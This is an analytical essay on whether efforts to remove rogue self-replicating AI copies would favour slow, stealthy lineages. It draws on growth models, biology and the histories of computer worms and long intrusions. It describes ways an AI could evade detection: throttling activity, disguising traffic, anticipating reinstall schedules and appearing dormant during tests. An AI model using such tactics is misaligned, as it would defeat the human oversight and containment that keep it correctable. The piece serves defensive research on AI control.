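A search that removes 99% of a population can still fail, especially if the remaining 1% are the hardest to find. Suppose 9,900 of a population's 10,000 copies are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each sweep finds 95% of the easy copies but only 30% of the hard ones, and the sweeps come too quickly for any copying in between.

| Sweep | Copies found | Easy copies left | Hard copies left |
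|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,435 | 495 | 70 |
| 2 | 491 | 25 | 49 |
| 3 | 38 | 1 | 34 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 24 |

This looks like success to the defenders, because the number of copies they find falls from more than 9,000 in the first sweep to 11 in the fourth. Each further sweep takes as much effort as the first and finds fewer copies. If they stop after the fourth sweep and the remaining 24 copies grow at the quiet lineage's rate of 0.03 a day, the population returns to 10,000 in about 200 days. Every copy is then hard to find, and a sweep that once removed 94% of the population removes only 30%.

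Defenders may not be able to tell whether a clean-up failed. In California, biologists have disagreed for years over whether newly discovered Mediterranean fruit flies are recent arrivals or descendants of flies that survived earlier eradication campaigns, since a small population can go undetected for a long time. If rogue copies reappeared six months after a clean-up, investigators would similarly have to determine whether some had survived or a second escape had occurred, although comparing the copies' files might help.

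The example pessimistically assumes that hard copies exist before the search begins, that their descendants are equally hard to find, and that defenders use the same tools in every sweep. In practice, defenders could study the copies they had caught and improve the scan. If the fifth sweep found 90% of the hard copies, two or three more would probably find the rest.

### Permanent but bounded

The main reply to this case is that people live with many things they can't get rid of. In an older feasibility study, *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien reported that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest animal from any continent, despite many attempts. Rabbits and foxes do serious and continuing damage in Australia, but they don't threaten to end human control of it.

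Fighting a population can also be worthwhile even if it is never eradicated. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* reports that managing invasive plants can reduce their cover, help native plants recover and prevent further spread even when some invaders remain. Thompson and colleagues give three meanings of having an outbreak "under control": eliminating the disease from an area, stopping it from growing, or keeping severe cases below a chosen level. A rogue AI population that can't be eliminated could still be under control in either of the last two senses.

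Computer crime already does lasting, large-scale harm. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) puts the cost of cybercrime, viruses, worms and phishing at trillions of dollars a year but describes the problem as largely manageable. Some worms have persisted for years without causing a catastrophe.

The comparison with rabbits is weakest where it assumes that the damage will stay within familiar limits. Unlike rabbits, copies of an AI agent might be able to change their behaviour all at once, if they shared instructions or could fetch new ones. But copies that had lost contact with one another or were still working on unrelated tasks would have no obvious way to act together. Entrenchment preserves the option of acting later, but it doesn't supply the coordination, resources or access that a catastrophe would require.

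How much permanence matters depends on an entrenched population's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Suppose a fast population has a 10% chance of causing one before defenders eliminate it, while a hidden population has a 1% chance every year for as long as it exists. The hidden population's cumulative risk stays below 10% for the first ten years, but reaches $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, after 50 years. If its annual chance is instead one in 100,000, its cumulative risk after 50 years is only 0.05%, and the fast population is far more dangerous.

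## Whether takedowns favour slow, hidden copies

Both cases assume that takedowns will leave behind a population of slow, hidden copies. The numbers chosen for the invented example of a noisy and a quiet lineage guaranteed that result. Noisy copies made 7.5 times as many new copies as quiet ones, but defenders removed them 32 times as often. If defenders had removed noisy copies at the same rate, but only 7.5 times as often as quiet ones, the quiet lineage would have lost about 0.043 copies per copy per day instead of 0.01, and it would have shrunk too. Whether a hidden population forms therefore depends on how steeply the risk of takedown rises as a copy becomes more active.

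### A model with a best speed

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let $v$ be a copy's visible activity, in arbitrary units that cover its login attempts, network traffic and spending. Each unit of activity yields $b$ new copies a day, so a copy that is twice as active spreads twice as fast. Takedowns remove $cv^2$ copies per copy per day, so a copy that is twice as active runs four times the risk. Background turnover removes another $m$, whatever the copy does. The growth rate is

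$$r = bv - cv^2 - m$$

A small increase in activity raises copying at a rate of $b$ and takedowns at a rate of $2cv$. More activity pays off until the two are equal, which gives the best level of activity:

$$v^* = \frac{b}{2c}$$

Putting this back into the first equation gives the best growth rate any lineage can have:

$$r^* = \frac{b^2}{2c} - \frac{b^2}{4c} - m = \frac{b^2}{4c} - m$$

With $b = 0.3$, the results are:

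| Search intensity $c$ | Turnover $m$ per day | Best activity $v^*$ | Best growth rate per day | The best lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.5 | +0.205 | doubles every 3.4 days |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.5 | +0.055 | doubles every 12.6 days |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | −0.005 | halves every 139 days |

Defenders search three times as intensely in the second row as in the first, and the best activity level falls to a third of what it was, so takedowns favour slower copies in this model.

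Takedowns favour slow, hidden copies only if some copies are slower than the rest. After the search tripled, a lineage that kept its activity at 1.5 would shrink at a rate of 0.245 a day, so 10,000 copies would be down to the last one in about 38 days. Lineages with an activity between roughly 0.07 and 0.93 would keep growing. If the population already contains a few of these, or if one appears before the faster copies are gone, a hidden population forms. If every copy stays at 1.5, tripling the search ends the outbreak.

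### When the fastest copies win

The squared term is doing most of the work here. Suppose instead that takedowns rise only in proportion to activity, at a rate of $cv$. The growth rate becomes

$$r = (b - c)v - m$$

As long as $c$ is smaller than $b$, more activity always means faster growth, so the fastest viable lineage wins, at whatever speed its hardware, bandwidth and money allow. Raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.25 cuts the growth of a very active lineage ($v = 3$) from 0.58 to 0.13 a day and that of a quiet one ($v = 0.5$) from 0.08 to 0.005, but the active lineage still grows faster. Once $c$ exceeds $b$, every lineage shrinks. The least active copies then last longest, so their share of the population rises as the population dies out.

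There are reasons to expect the steeper curve. A copy can do its safest things first, such as using the one server that nobody monitors, and must take greater risks to do more. Similarly, the model in *Hormones as adaptive control systems in juvenile fish* assumes that the danger from predators accelerates as a fish feeds more, because the fish uses the safest places and times first. Investigators also tend to act when they connect two odd events, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of events.

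The risk of being caught may also rise only in proportion to a copy's activity, or more slowly. An alarm that has a fixed chance of catching each suspicious login catches copies in proportion to how often they log in. A security team that can clean only 500 machines a day removes a smaller share of a lineage as it grows, which favours lineages that grow quickly. All of these accounts are plausible, and without measurements of how the risk to an AI agent rises with its activity, it's hard to say which effect would dominate.

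A removal rate that rises in proportion to activity can still favour slower copies if something else limits the fast ones. Suppose copies crash their machines at a rate of $0.1v^2$ per day, where $v$ is their activity. With no search, the best activity is 1.5. A search that removes each copy at a rate of $0.15v$ per day lowers it to 0.75.

Fisheries biologists have studied a similar problem, because gillnets and baited hooks mostly catch fish that are out foraging. Claireaux, Jørgensen and Enberg (2018), in *Evolutionary effects of fishing gear on foraging behavior and life‐history traits*, modelled how fish would evolve under different kinds of gear. In the model, the risk from fishing rose linearly with foraging, and foraging also exposed fish to predators. Compared with fishing that caught all fish alike, gear that targeted foraging fish led to less foraging, and gear that targeted resting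 fish led to more. The changes were mostly in behaviour and natural mortality, which are hard to observe in the wild. The traits that fisheries usually record, such as length and age at maturity, changed little with which fish the gear targeted.

Even for fish, it isn't settled whether fishing favours timidity. Claireaux and colleagues describe an opposing effect, in which fishing shortens lives and so favours animals that grow and breed early, which requires bolder feeding. In a model by Andersen, Marty and Arlinghaus that included fishing of this kind, selection favoured more boldness under most of the conditions they tried.

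### Hunting visible copies or reinstalling machines

Defenders can raise $c$ by searching harder for suspicious activity, or raise $m$ by reinstalling and replacing machines more often. These two approaches affect which copies survive in different ways.

In the first model, $m$ does not appear in the formula for $v^*$. Turnover lowers every lineage's growth rate by the same amount, so it removes slow copies without giving them any advantage over fast ones. Hunting changes which lineages grow fastest, and it has diminishing returns because the best growth rate depends on $1/c$. Starting from the first row of the table, defenders would have to search more than 11 times as intensely to make the best lineage shrink by hunting alone, or reinstall the average machine every four and a half days to do it by turnover alone. If they searched three times as intensely, reinstalling every 12.5 days would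 be enough.

Hunting also makes its own results hard to interpret. At the best activity level, takedowns remove $b^2/4c$ copies per copy per day, which is 0.225 in the first row and 0.075 in the second. After the population has adapted to a search three times as intense, the share of copies that defenders remove each day falls to a third of what it was. Defenders would see fewer incidents and captures, as they also would if the population were dying out.

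Turnover is neutral only while free machines are plentiful. Once a population has filled nearly all the machines it can use, the lineage with the highest basic reproduction number wins. In this model that number is $bv/(cv^2 + m)$, which is highest at $v = \sqrt{m/c}$. With $c = 0.3$ and $m = 0.02$, the favoured activity is 0.26, about half its value in a growing population, so crowding by itself favours slower copies. But increasing $m$ to 0.05 raises the favoured activity to 0.41. In a crowded population, turnover therefore selects slightly against patience, because a copy that will soon be gone anyway gains less from caution.

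Biology has a close parallel. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* examines how deaths from outside causes change the best way for an animal to divide its resources between growth and repair. In most cases where higher mortality had an effect, it led to less repair and faster growth. It had no effect where crowding reduced survival equally at every age.

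Frequent reinstallation looks like the better tool against slow copies, if it deletes them. It would instead select for copies that can survive a reinstall, for example by getting into the backup used to restore the machine. It is also expensive, because nearly all the machines defenders reinstall will be clean.

### Copies that hide their speed

So far $c$ has described the defenders' search, but it also depends on the copy. A lineage that disguises its traffic as ordinary business software has a lower $c$ than one that doesn't, even if both are equally active. A lower $c$ is an advantage at any speed above zero, under both the squared and proportional models. The case that takedowns favour stealth is therefore much more robust than the case that they favour patience.

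Stealth also weakens the pressure towards patience. Suppose a lineage in the second row of the table finds a disguise that cuts its $c$ from 0.3 to 0.15. Its best activity doubles to 1.0, and its doubling time falls from 12.6 days to 5.3. Selection would then favour descendants that sped up, and only lineages that couldn't hide any better would stay slow.

Something like this happened in an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate inside a simulated world. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how the researcher Ofria tried to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed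 level for a while and then began to rise again.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they appeared dead during the test and went back to replicating quickly afterwards. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then outpace its ancestors in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

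These deletions targeted speed, and they produced fast organisms that looked slow, even though none of the organisms could reason about being tested. This is a single anecdote from a simulation with a high mutation rate, where generations pass far more quickly than they would for copies that have to break into servers. It still suggests that defenders should measure copies where they run and compare them with their relatives, instead of relying on how a captured copy behaves in a laboratory.

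### Competitive release

Takedowns can also help quiet copies indirectly, by removing the rivals that were limiting their growth. Cancer researchers call this *competitive release*. A tumour usually contains some cells that a drug can kill and a few that resist it. As Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, treatment at the highest tolerable dose wipes out the sensitive cells, and the resistant ones multiply rapidly because they no longer face competition.

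Zhang and colleagues tested *adaptive therapy*, a treatment designed to avoid this by leaving many sensitive cells alive. Resistance usually puts a cell at some disadvantage, so while the patient is off the drug, the sensitive cells should outgrow the resistant ones and hold them back. The 17 men in the trial had metastatic prostate cancer that standard hormone treatment no longer controlled. Each took the drug abiraterone until his level of PSA, a blood protein that tracks the amount of tumour, had fallen by more than half. He then stopped until his PSA returned to its starting level, and the cycle began again.

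The comparison group consisted of 16 men at the same hospital who met the same entry requirements but had chosen continuous treatment.

| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy spent an average of 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. The differences between the two groups are large, but the trial was small, took place at one hospital and did not assign patients at random. Men who opted for an experimental schedule may have differed from those who didn't in ways that affected their survival.

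Timing seems to matter too. Earlier trials of intermittent hormone treatment, which gave every patient the same fixed schedule, found little or no benefit, according to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*. Zhang and colleagues attribute one such failure to an initial eight months of continuous treatment. In their simulations, that treatment nearly wiped out the sensitive cells, leaving too few to compete with the resistant ones.

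Competitive release can happen among rogue AIs only if the lineages compete for something scarce. Suppose the noisy and quiet lineages from the original example can run only on the same 10,000 badly secured servers, and a copying attempt succeeds only if it reaches a free one. Before any search, the noisy lineage fills all but about one server in 30, so the quiet lineage makes only 0.0013 new copies per existing copy per day. It loses 0.01 to turnover and therefore halves every 80 days. When the search begins, the noisy lineage collapses within weeks and nearly all the servers become free. The quiet lineage, which had been shrinking, now grows at 0.02 a day and doubles every 35 days, even though defenders have started removing some of its copies too.

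This would not happen if free machines were plentiful. In the original example, where the two lineages did not compete, the search slowed the quiet lineage's growth from 0.03 a day to 0.02. A population in its first months, with millions of machines still to infect, would probably be closer to that case. Competition would matter sooner if copies depended on something rarer, such as stolen accounts with access to powerful graphics processors.

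Defenders could in theory do as the doctors do and leave some noisy copies running to suppress the quiet ones. That would be hard to justify, because noisy copies do far more damage. Doctors accept a partial response because they can't eliminate this kind of cancer. Unlike doctors, defenders can patch each server as they clean it, so that the quiet lineage can't move in.

### Natural selection or breeding

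Everything above assumes that natural selection acts on the copies without anyone steering it. Much of the debate about AI and evolution is about whether that assumption is reasonable.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks started the current debate in 2023. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy already meet the three conditions for natural selection, since developers copy the features of successful systems. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour in living things, and Hendrycks expected the same of AI, because companies and governments under pressure from rivals would adopt whatever agents worked best, including deceptive and power-seeking ones. His argument is about products that people choose to use, so it does not depend on any AI escaping.

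The 2026 warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry applies more directly to takedowns. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, any imperfect control over the reproduction of evolving AI will select most strongly for traits that help it escape that control. The researchers compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics and pests evolving resistance to pesticides. They add that an AI wouldn't need to be more intelligent than people to be dangerous, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals' behaviour with no intelligence at all. They want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

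The growth model supports part of this warning. Imperfect control does favour copies that are harder to catch, but whether it favours them "most strongly" depends on how good the control is. When control is weak, speed can matter most. With the weak search in the first row of the table, a lineage with an activity of 0.5 grows at 0.105 a day, while one with an activity of 1.5 grows at 0.205.

Boudry and Friederich object to inferring "selfishness" from "selection". They argue that we can tell little about which traits will spread from the three conditions alone, because dog breeding meets them too. Many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. Which traits spread depends on who controls reproduction and whether they select with foresight. Today's AI developers decide which systems get built and released, and they try to weed out deceitful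 ones, so Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated. They don't equate domestication with safety, because people also breed fighting dogs and armies may breed lethal machines.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied that nobody is in overall charge of this breeding. People who modify open-weight models may select for catching users' attention or evading filters even if the original developer selected for docility. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that selection by thousands of people with different tastes is still breeding, and that their different aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one direction. Müller and colleagues also point out that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which had no effect on how controllable the animals were, while developers breed AI for cognitive ability. Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess programs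 for strength have not made them harder to control.

The two sides largely agree on the narrower question of what takedowns would do to a population that is already rogue. Boudry accepts that trying to eradicate "feral" AI systems, which copy themselves without human supervision, would select for copies that evade control, and that such systems would probably be very hard to eliminate completely.

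He expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He says defenders in that race catch up once they have recognised a new threat and updated their tools. If selection had made a lineage very hard to notice, defenders would take longer to recognise it, so the comparison fits conspicuous copies better than hidden ones.

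Boudry also argues that a drive for self-preservation or dominance would have to be programmed in or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be right about building a complicated new trait, but selection among copies that already differ is much faster. In the original example, the quiet lineage grew from half the population to more than 99% in 100 days, long enough for an average quiet copy to make about four new ones.

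How quickly sorting could begin depends on how much real copies would vary. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without any source of variation, which makes them a marginal case of natural selection at best. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- it can start new instances of itself
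- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
- something changes them, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
- something selects among the variants, which could be survival or evasion
- it has access to an outside environment, such as cloud servers

Agents made of editable text files would vary and pass their changes on to their copies, and takedowns would select among the variants. Exact copies of fixed files wouldn't vary, so takedowns might wipe them out but wouldn't make them any slower or better hidden.

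On whether any of this is close, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They concede that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry maintains that current language models are not in any feedback loop in which their behaviour affects how many copies are made. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

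### Patience without selection

An AI agent that can plan could work out that defenders remove conspicuous copies and decide to spread slowly from the first day, without selection making it patient. Boudry and Friederich similarly suggest that feral AI systems with enough self-awareness might direct their own evolution according to explicit criteria, and they offer this as a reason to doubt that blind selection will shape advanced AI. Such planning could also produce a hidden population even if the copies don't vary, and before defenders have removed any.

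In the model's terms, a planning agent estimates $c$ and sets its activity to $b/2c$. Underestimating $c$ harms its lineage more than overestimating it by the same factor. Suppose the true value is 0.3 and turnover is 0.02. An agent that thinks $c$ is 0.1 chooses an activity of 1.5, and its lineage shrinks by 0.245 a day. An agent that thinks $c$ is 0.9 chooses an activity of 0.17, and its lineage still grows, doubling every 32 days instead of the 12.6 days it would take with a correct estimate. An agent unsure how closely people were watching would therefore have reason to err on the side of going slowly, and might end up more patient than selection alone would have made it.

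Planned patience is also easier to reverse than slowness produced by selection. A planning agent can speed up when the search stops. A lineage that selection has made slow may have lost the instructions or tools for spreading quickly, in which case it stays slow until a faster variant appears.

Many real cases might fall in between, where agents redesign their descendants and takedowns affect which ones survive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree in which each program designs its successors. In this model, reproductive success doesn't have to rise over time and can even fall towards zero, because a successful program may design unsuccessful descendants. It converges on the highest level the population can reach if success has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of founding a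 line of descendants just like itself. Rogue agents that usually copied their files exactly would come close to meeting the second condition. Harris also finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's reproductive success, selection favours deception and capability together, much as takedowns can favour copies that are both stealthy and fast.

Harris assumes that each program's success rate is fixed and that AIs don't adjust their designs in response to what people do. The first assumption would fail if defenders changed how they search, and the second would fail if an AI could plan. An AI that plans could also get around routine turnover, which is harder to escape through blind selection. For example, if a company reinstalled its servers on the first Sunday of every month, the AI could read the maintenance calendar and copy itself elsewhere the day before. Reinstalling at random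 times would remove that warning.

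## How long hidden software has lasted

The growth models so far have used invented figures for how quickly routine maintenance removes copies. Some real figures come from computer *worms*, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine across a network. Researchers have tracked a few worms for years. These histories, together with records of long intrusions by spies and criminals, allow a rough test of whether slow, quiet programs outlast fast, loud ones, and which do more harm.

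### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001, about two weeks after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. The first version infected few machines because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses, and analysts at a security company worked out how it operated within days. A corrected version began spreading on 19 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours. Their monitoring network detected the surge that morning.

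Noticing the worm early did little to contain it. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 20 July only because its author had written it to stop on the 20th of each month. On 1 August it started again and reached about 275,000 computers within a day. Moore and colleagues checked a sample of the original victims every day. In the last week of July, the share that was patched grew by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage. After the worm came back, the share rose from 32% to 64%. Recovering from Code Red and Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, cost an estimated $2.6 billion.

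Slammer spread much faster than Code Red, which had taken about 37 minutes to double. When Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. At that pace, one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but the worm soon used up the available bandwidth, which slowed its spread. It still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

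Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimate in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected almost every machine it could. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic disabled cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle.

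Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop it, but nobody could miss it, which was partly luck. Moore and colleagues warn that if it had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. A program can therefore spread fast and then go quiet, unlike either the noisy or the quiet lineage in the invented example. Defenders who expect hidden copies to spread slowly could miss a population that did all its copying in one night.

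### A slow worm on paper

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver predicted very fast worms in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), published the year before Slammer. They also described a slower kind that nobody had built, which would spread only when machines contacted each other in ordinary use. They expected it to be much harder to detect because it would cause almost no unusual traffic, and they argued that it could take over more than 10 million machines.

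Their estimate came from file-sharing records at a large university, where about 5,800 computers exchanged data with 9 million different internet addresses elsewhere in November 2001. If a worm had started on all 5,800 and could infect every machine they contacted, it would have reached roughly 9 million machines in a month, or sooner if the newly infected machines also spread it. This assumes that one flaw would work on nearly all of those machines and that nobody would notice. Staniford and colleagues also say they didn't know how large the whole file-sharing network was, or whether the university was typical of it.

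The worm would be slow only compared with Code Red and Slammer. To grow from 5,800 machines to 9 million in 30 days, it would have to double every 2.8 days, which is close to the *noisy* lineage's doubling time of 2.4 days when nobody is searching. The paper therefore makes a case for stealth but not for patience.

An incomplete clean-up is also worrying because, if a worm's author can send new instructions to surviving copies, a few thousand of them are enough to start another outbreak when the author finds a new flaw. Starting from 3,000 copies instead of one saves the faster, noisy lineage about four weeks and the slower, quiet lineage about nine months.

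Code Red came back every month after its first outbreak, and by the time Staniford and colleagues published their paper, it was growing stronger with each return. They could not explain why. They report that competition from Code Red II had held it back for a while, and that Code Red II shut itself down on 1 October 2001, as its author had intended. The loss of this competitor may have helped Code Red grow, but nobody tested this.

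### Conficker, eighteen years on

The best measurements of how long abandoned software survives come from Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Infected machines contacted a changing list of internet addresses every day for instructions. In early 2009 an alliance of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, took over most of those addresses. This cut the worm's creators off from most of the infected machines and gave researchers a record of every machine that tried to make contact.

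Counts of infections fell slowly:

- 2008: as many as 15 million machines, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017)
- October 2009: more than 7 million addresses, in figures from the Working Group that eWeek reported
- January 2011: more than 5 million computers
- 2014: nearly a million machines, according to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*
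- 2015: more than 700,000 addresses, according to the internet-security company DomainTools

These figures are not all comparable, because one machine can show up under many addresses. In two weeks of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw 2 million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in the same ten minutes. The security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million Conficker infections in 2017, but it used its own counting method, so the figure doesn't show that the worm had recovered.

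Asghari and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the number of addresses seen per hour. In the median of the 62 countries they studied, the infected population shrank by 37% a year after its peak, which usually came around the end of 2010. The yearly decline was about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, a population halves every 18 months, and 10,000 copies take about ten years to fall to 100.

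That is a loss of 0.13% a day, about an eighth of the 1% that the invented example assumed for background turnover alone. With turnover that low, the quiet lineage would grow at 0.029 a day during the search instead of 0.02. The real figure includes removals by antivirus software as well as routine replacement. It is also a net figure. Some companies caught the worm again after cleaning it out, so machines were being cleaned faster than the decline suggests.

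### Why people left Conficker in place

Conficker lasted mostly because the owners of infected machines did not remove it, and because it seemed to matter little once its creators had lost control of it. It was neither slow nor well hidden. It spread very quickly at first, modern antivirus software recognises it almost instantly, and researchers could see most of the infected machines trying to contact its control servers every day.

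In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the market share of the old Windows versions it infected, so owners of infected machines were less likely than other users to upgrade. After adjusting for differences in computing development, Asghari and colleagues found that countries where unlicensed software was common had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries where it was rare. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates.

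Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help internet providers warn infected customers, but Conficker declined no faster in those countries than elsewhere. Two North American providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some providers may have decided that a worm without a controller wasn't worth the expense. That would be an example of the entrenchment calculation described earlier, because the damage looked too small to justify the cost of a search.

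The providers may have underestimated the danger, because machines that had kept the harmless-looking Conficker were often open to other malware. When Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker with GameOver Zeus, a more serious criminal network, about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also had Conficker. When they matched the addresses day by day, the overlap was 6%, still far more than they would have expected from two rare infections.

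Industrial sites had a different reason for leaving the worm alone. Carhart and Hoff (2026) report in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* that Conficker is still spreading in factories and other plants whose control computers may be decades old. Some of these machines run around the clock and are too old for current security software, and the supplier's contract may forbid changes. A badly planned clean-up can stop production or endanger workers, so it may do more harm than the worm. Carhart and Hoff investigate such cases for the security company Dragos, and often find 10 to 70 different old infections at one site.

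WannaCry struck computers in more than 150 countries within hours in 2017. A researcher halted most of the damage by registering an internet address that the program checked before encrypting files. Although the worm was very conspicuous, it still circulates nine years later inside some isolated industrial networks because they can't reach that address.

These cases suggest that neglect can preserve copies of a rogue AI even when anyone who looked could find them. But the most neglected machines are often poor hosts for AI. A control computer from 2003 can't run a useful language model, and without an internet connection it can't use one running elsewhere.

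Early on, criminals used Conficker to sell fake antivirus software, and police later tied the worm to a $72 million fraud ring. Since then it has mainly slowed down or crashed old equipment, and Carhart and Hoff describe cases where old infections disrupted operations. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, says that Conficker has hurt industrial companies more than China, Russia and Iran put together. He gives no figures for this claim, and his company sells protection against such infections, but small amounts of damage at many sites over 18 years could add up to a large total.

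### Malware that comes with the device

BadBox 2.0 is a more recent criminal network, made up mostly of cheap Android devices such as television boxes, tablets and projectors, many of which were sold with hidden software already installed. The security company HUMAN, which exposed the network in March 2025, counted more than a million infected devices. Google sued the operators that July and put the number at over 10 million. The operators made money from advertising fraud and by selling other criminals access to the owners' home internet connections, and neither activity gives owners much reason to suspect their devices.

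Owners usually can't remove software built into a device's system files, even by resetting the device. Ordinarily, such software disappears mainly when somebody throws the device away. The FBI advised people to consider disconnecting suspicious devices. An earlier version of BadBox had come to light in 2023, and German authorities cut off about 30,000 infected devices in December 2024, but the criminals could replace the devices they lost as long as people kept buying infected products.

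BadBox 2.0 is good evidence that a very large hidden population can make money without the owners of the infected devices noticing. It is weaker evidence about growth, because the software mostly spread through shops and app downloads instead of copying itself from device to device. A rogue AI population would have to get into the supply chain to spread the same way.

### Intruders who stay for years

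Governments carried out the most patient known intrusions. In 2019 hackers entered the systems of SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages computer networks. From March 2020, updates to that software gave the hackers a hidden way into customers' networks. About 18,000 customers installed the altered updates. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

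The hackers then broke further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, or fewer than 1% of the customers they could have reached. This was patience in the strict sense, since they could have done much more much sooner. They had about nine months of access to some of the best-defended networks in the world before anyone raised the alarm.

US agencies saw signs that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had kept its access to some victims' systems for at least five years, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* reports that the group appeared to be preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war, and that its choice of targets didn't look like ordinary spying.

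Volt Typhoon has done far less harm per month than Slammer did. The danger is that the group could use its access to do damage whenever it chooses. Of the cases here, this one is closest to what people fear from a hidden AI population, and it shows that several years of restraint can be part of a plan to do serious damage later.

Five years is exceptional among the intrusions that investigators find. *Dwell time* is how long an intruder is in a computer system before being discovered. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the median every year. It was 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024, according to a news article reposted by Fixed Intel. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives 14 days for 2025. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often on network equipment that ordinary security tools don't monitor.

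The median's tenfold fall in a decade suggests that defenders have become much better at finding intruders. In 2025 organisations were the first to detect 52% of intrusions into their own systems, up from 43% the year before. But the median also depends on the mix of intruders. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment, so more ransomware brings the median down even if spies are as hard to find as ever. For espionage cases, the median in 2025 was 122 days, and one family of hidden software, BRICKSTORM, reached nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their activity records after 90 days, so they often can't tell how such an intruder got in or how far it went when they find it.

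If discovery is equally likely every day, a median of 14 days means a daily chance of about 5%, and a median of 122 days means about 0.6%. The quiet copies in the invented example had a 1% chance of takedown per day, or a median of 69 days. By this measure they are easier to find than the typical spy that Mandiant investigates, so their stealth is plausible.

### What the discovered cases leave out

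All of these figures come from software that somebody found. Suppose investigators find 80 of 100 intrusions, after a median of 14 days, and never find the other 20. The published median is 14 days whether those 20 last a month or a decade. Even if investigators learned of them and counted them as permanent, the median would rise only to about 20 days. A low median is therefore compatible with a sizeable minority of intruders who never leave, which is the group that matters for entrenchment.

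The missing cases could also make hidden software look more durable than it is. Background turnover removes half of the invented quiet copies before anyone notices them, and real programs removed the same way would not appear in any statistics. Volt Typhoon is famous partly because it lasted five years, whereas a quiet intrusion that ended by accident after three weeks would have attracted no attention.

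With that caution, the record gives little evidence that slow spreading by itself makes software last. Conficker and WannaCry spread fast and are still around, while Code Red II stopped on a date its author had set. The evidence for stealth is stronger, since espionage cases go undiscovered for nearly nine times as long as the median intrusion. Even so, the longest-lived worm survived mainly because its hosts were badly maintained and people had stopped worrying about it. The recent surge in patches will do little to protect such machines if nobody installs them.

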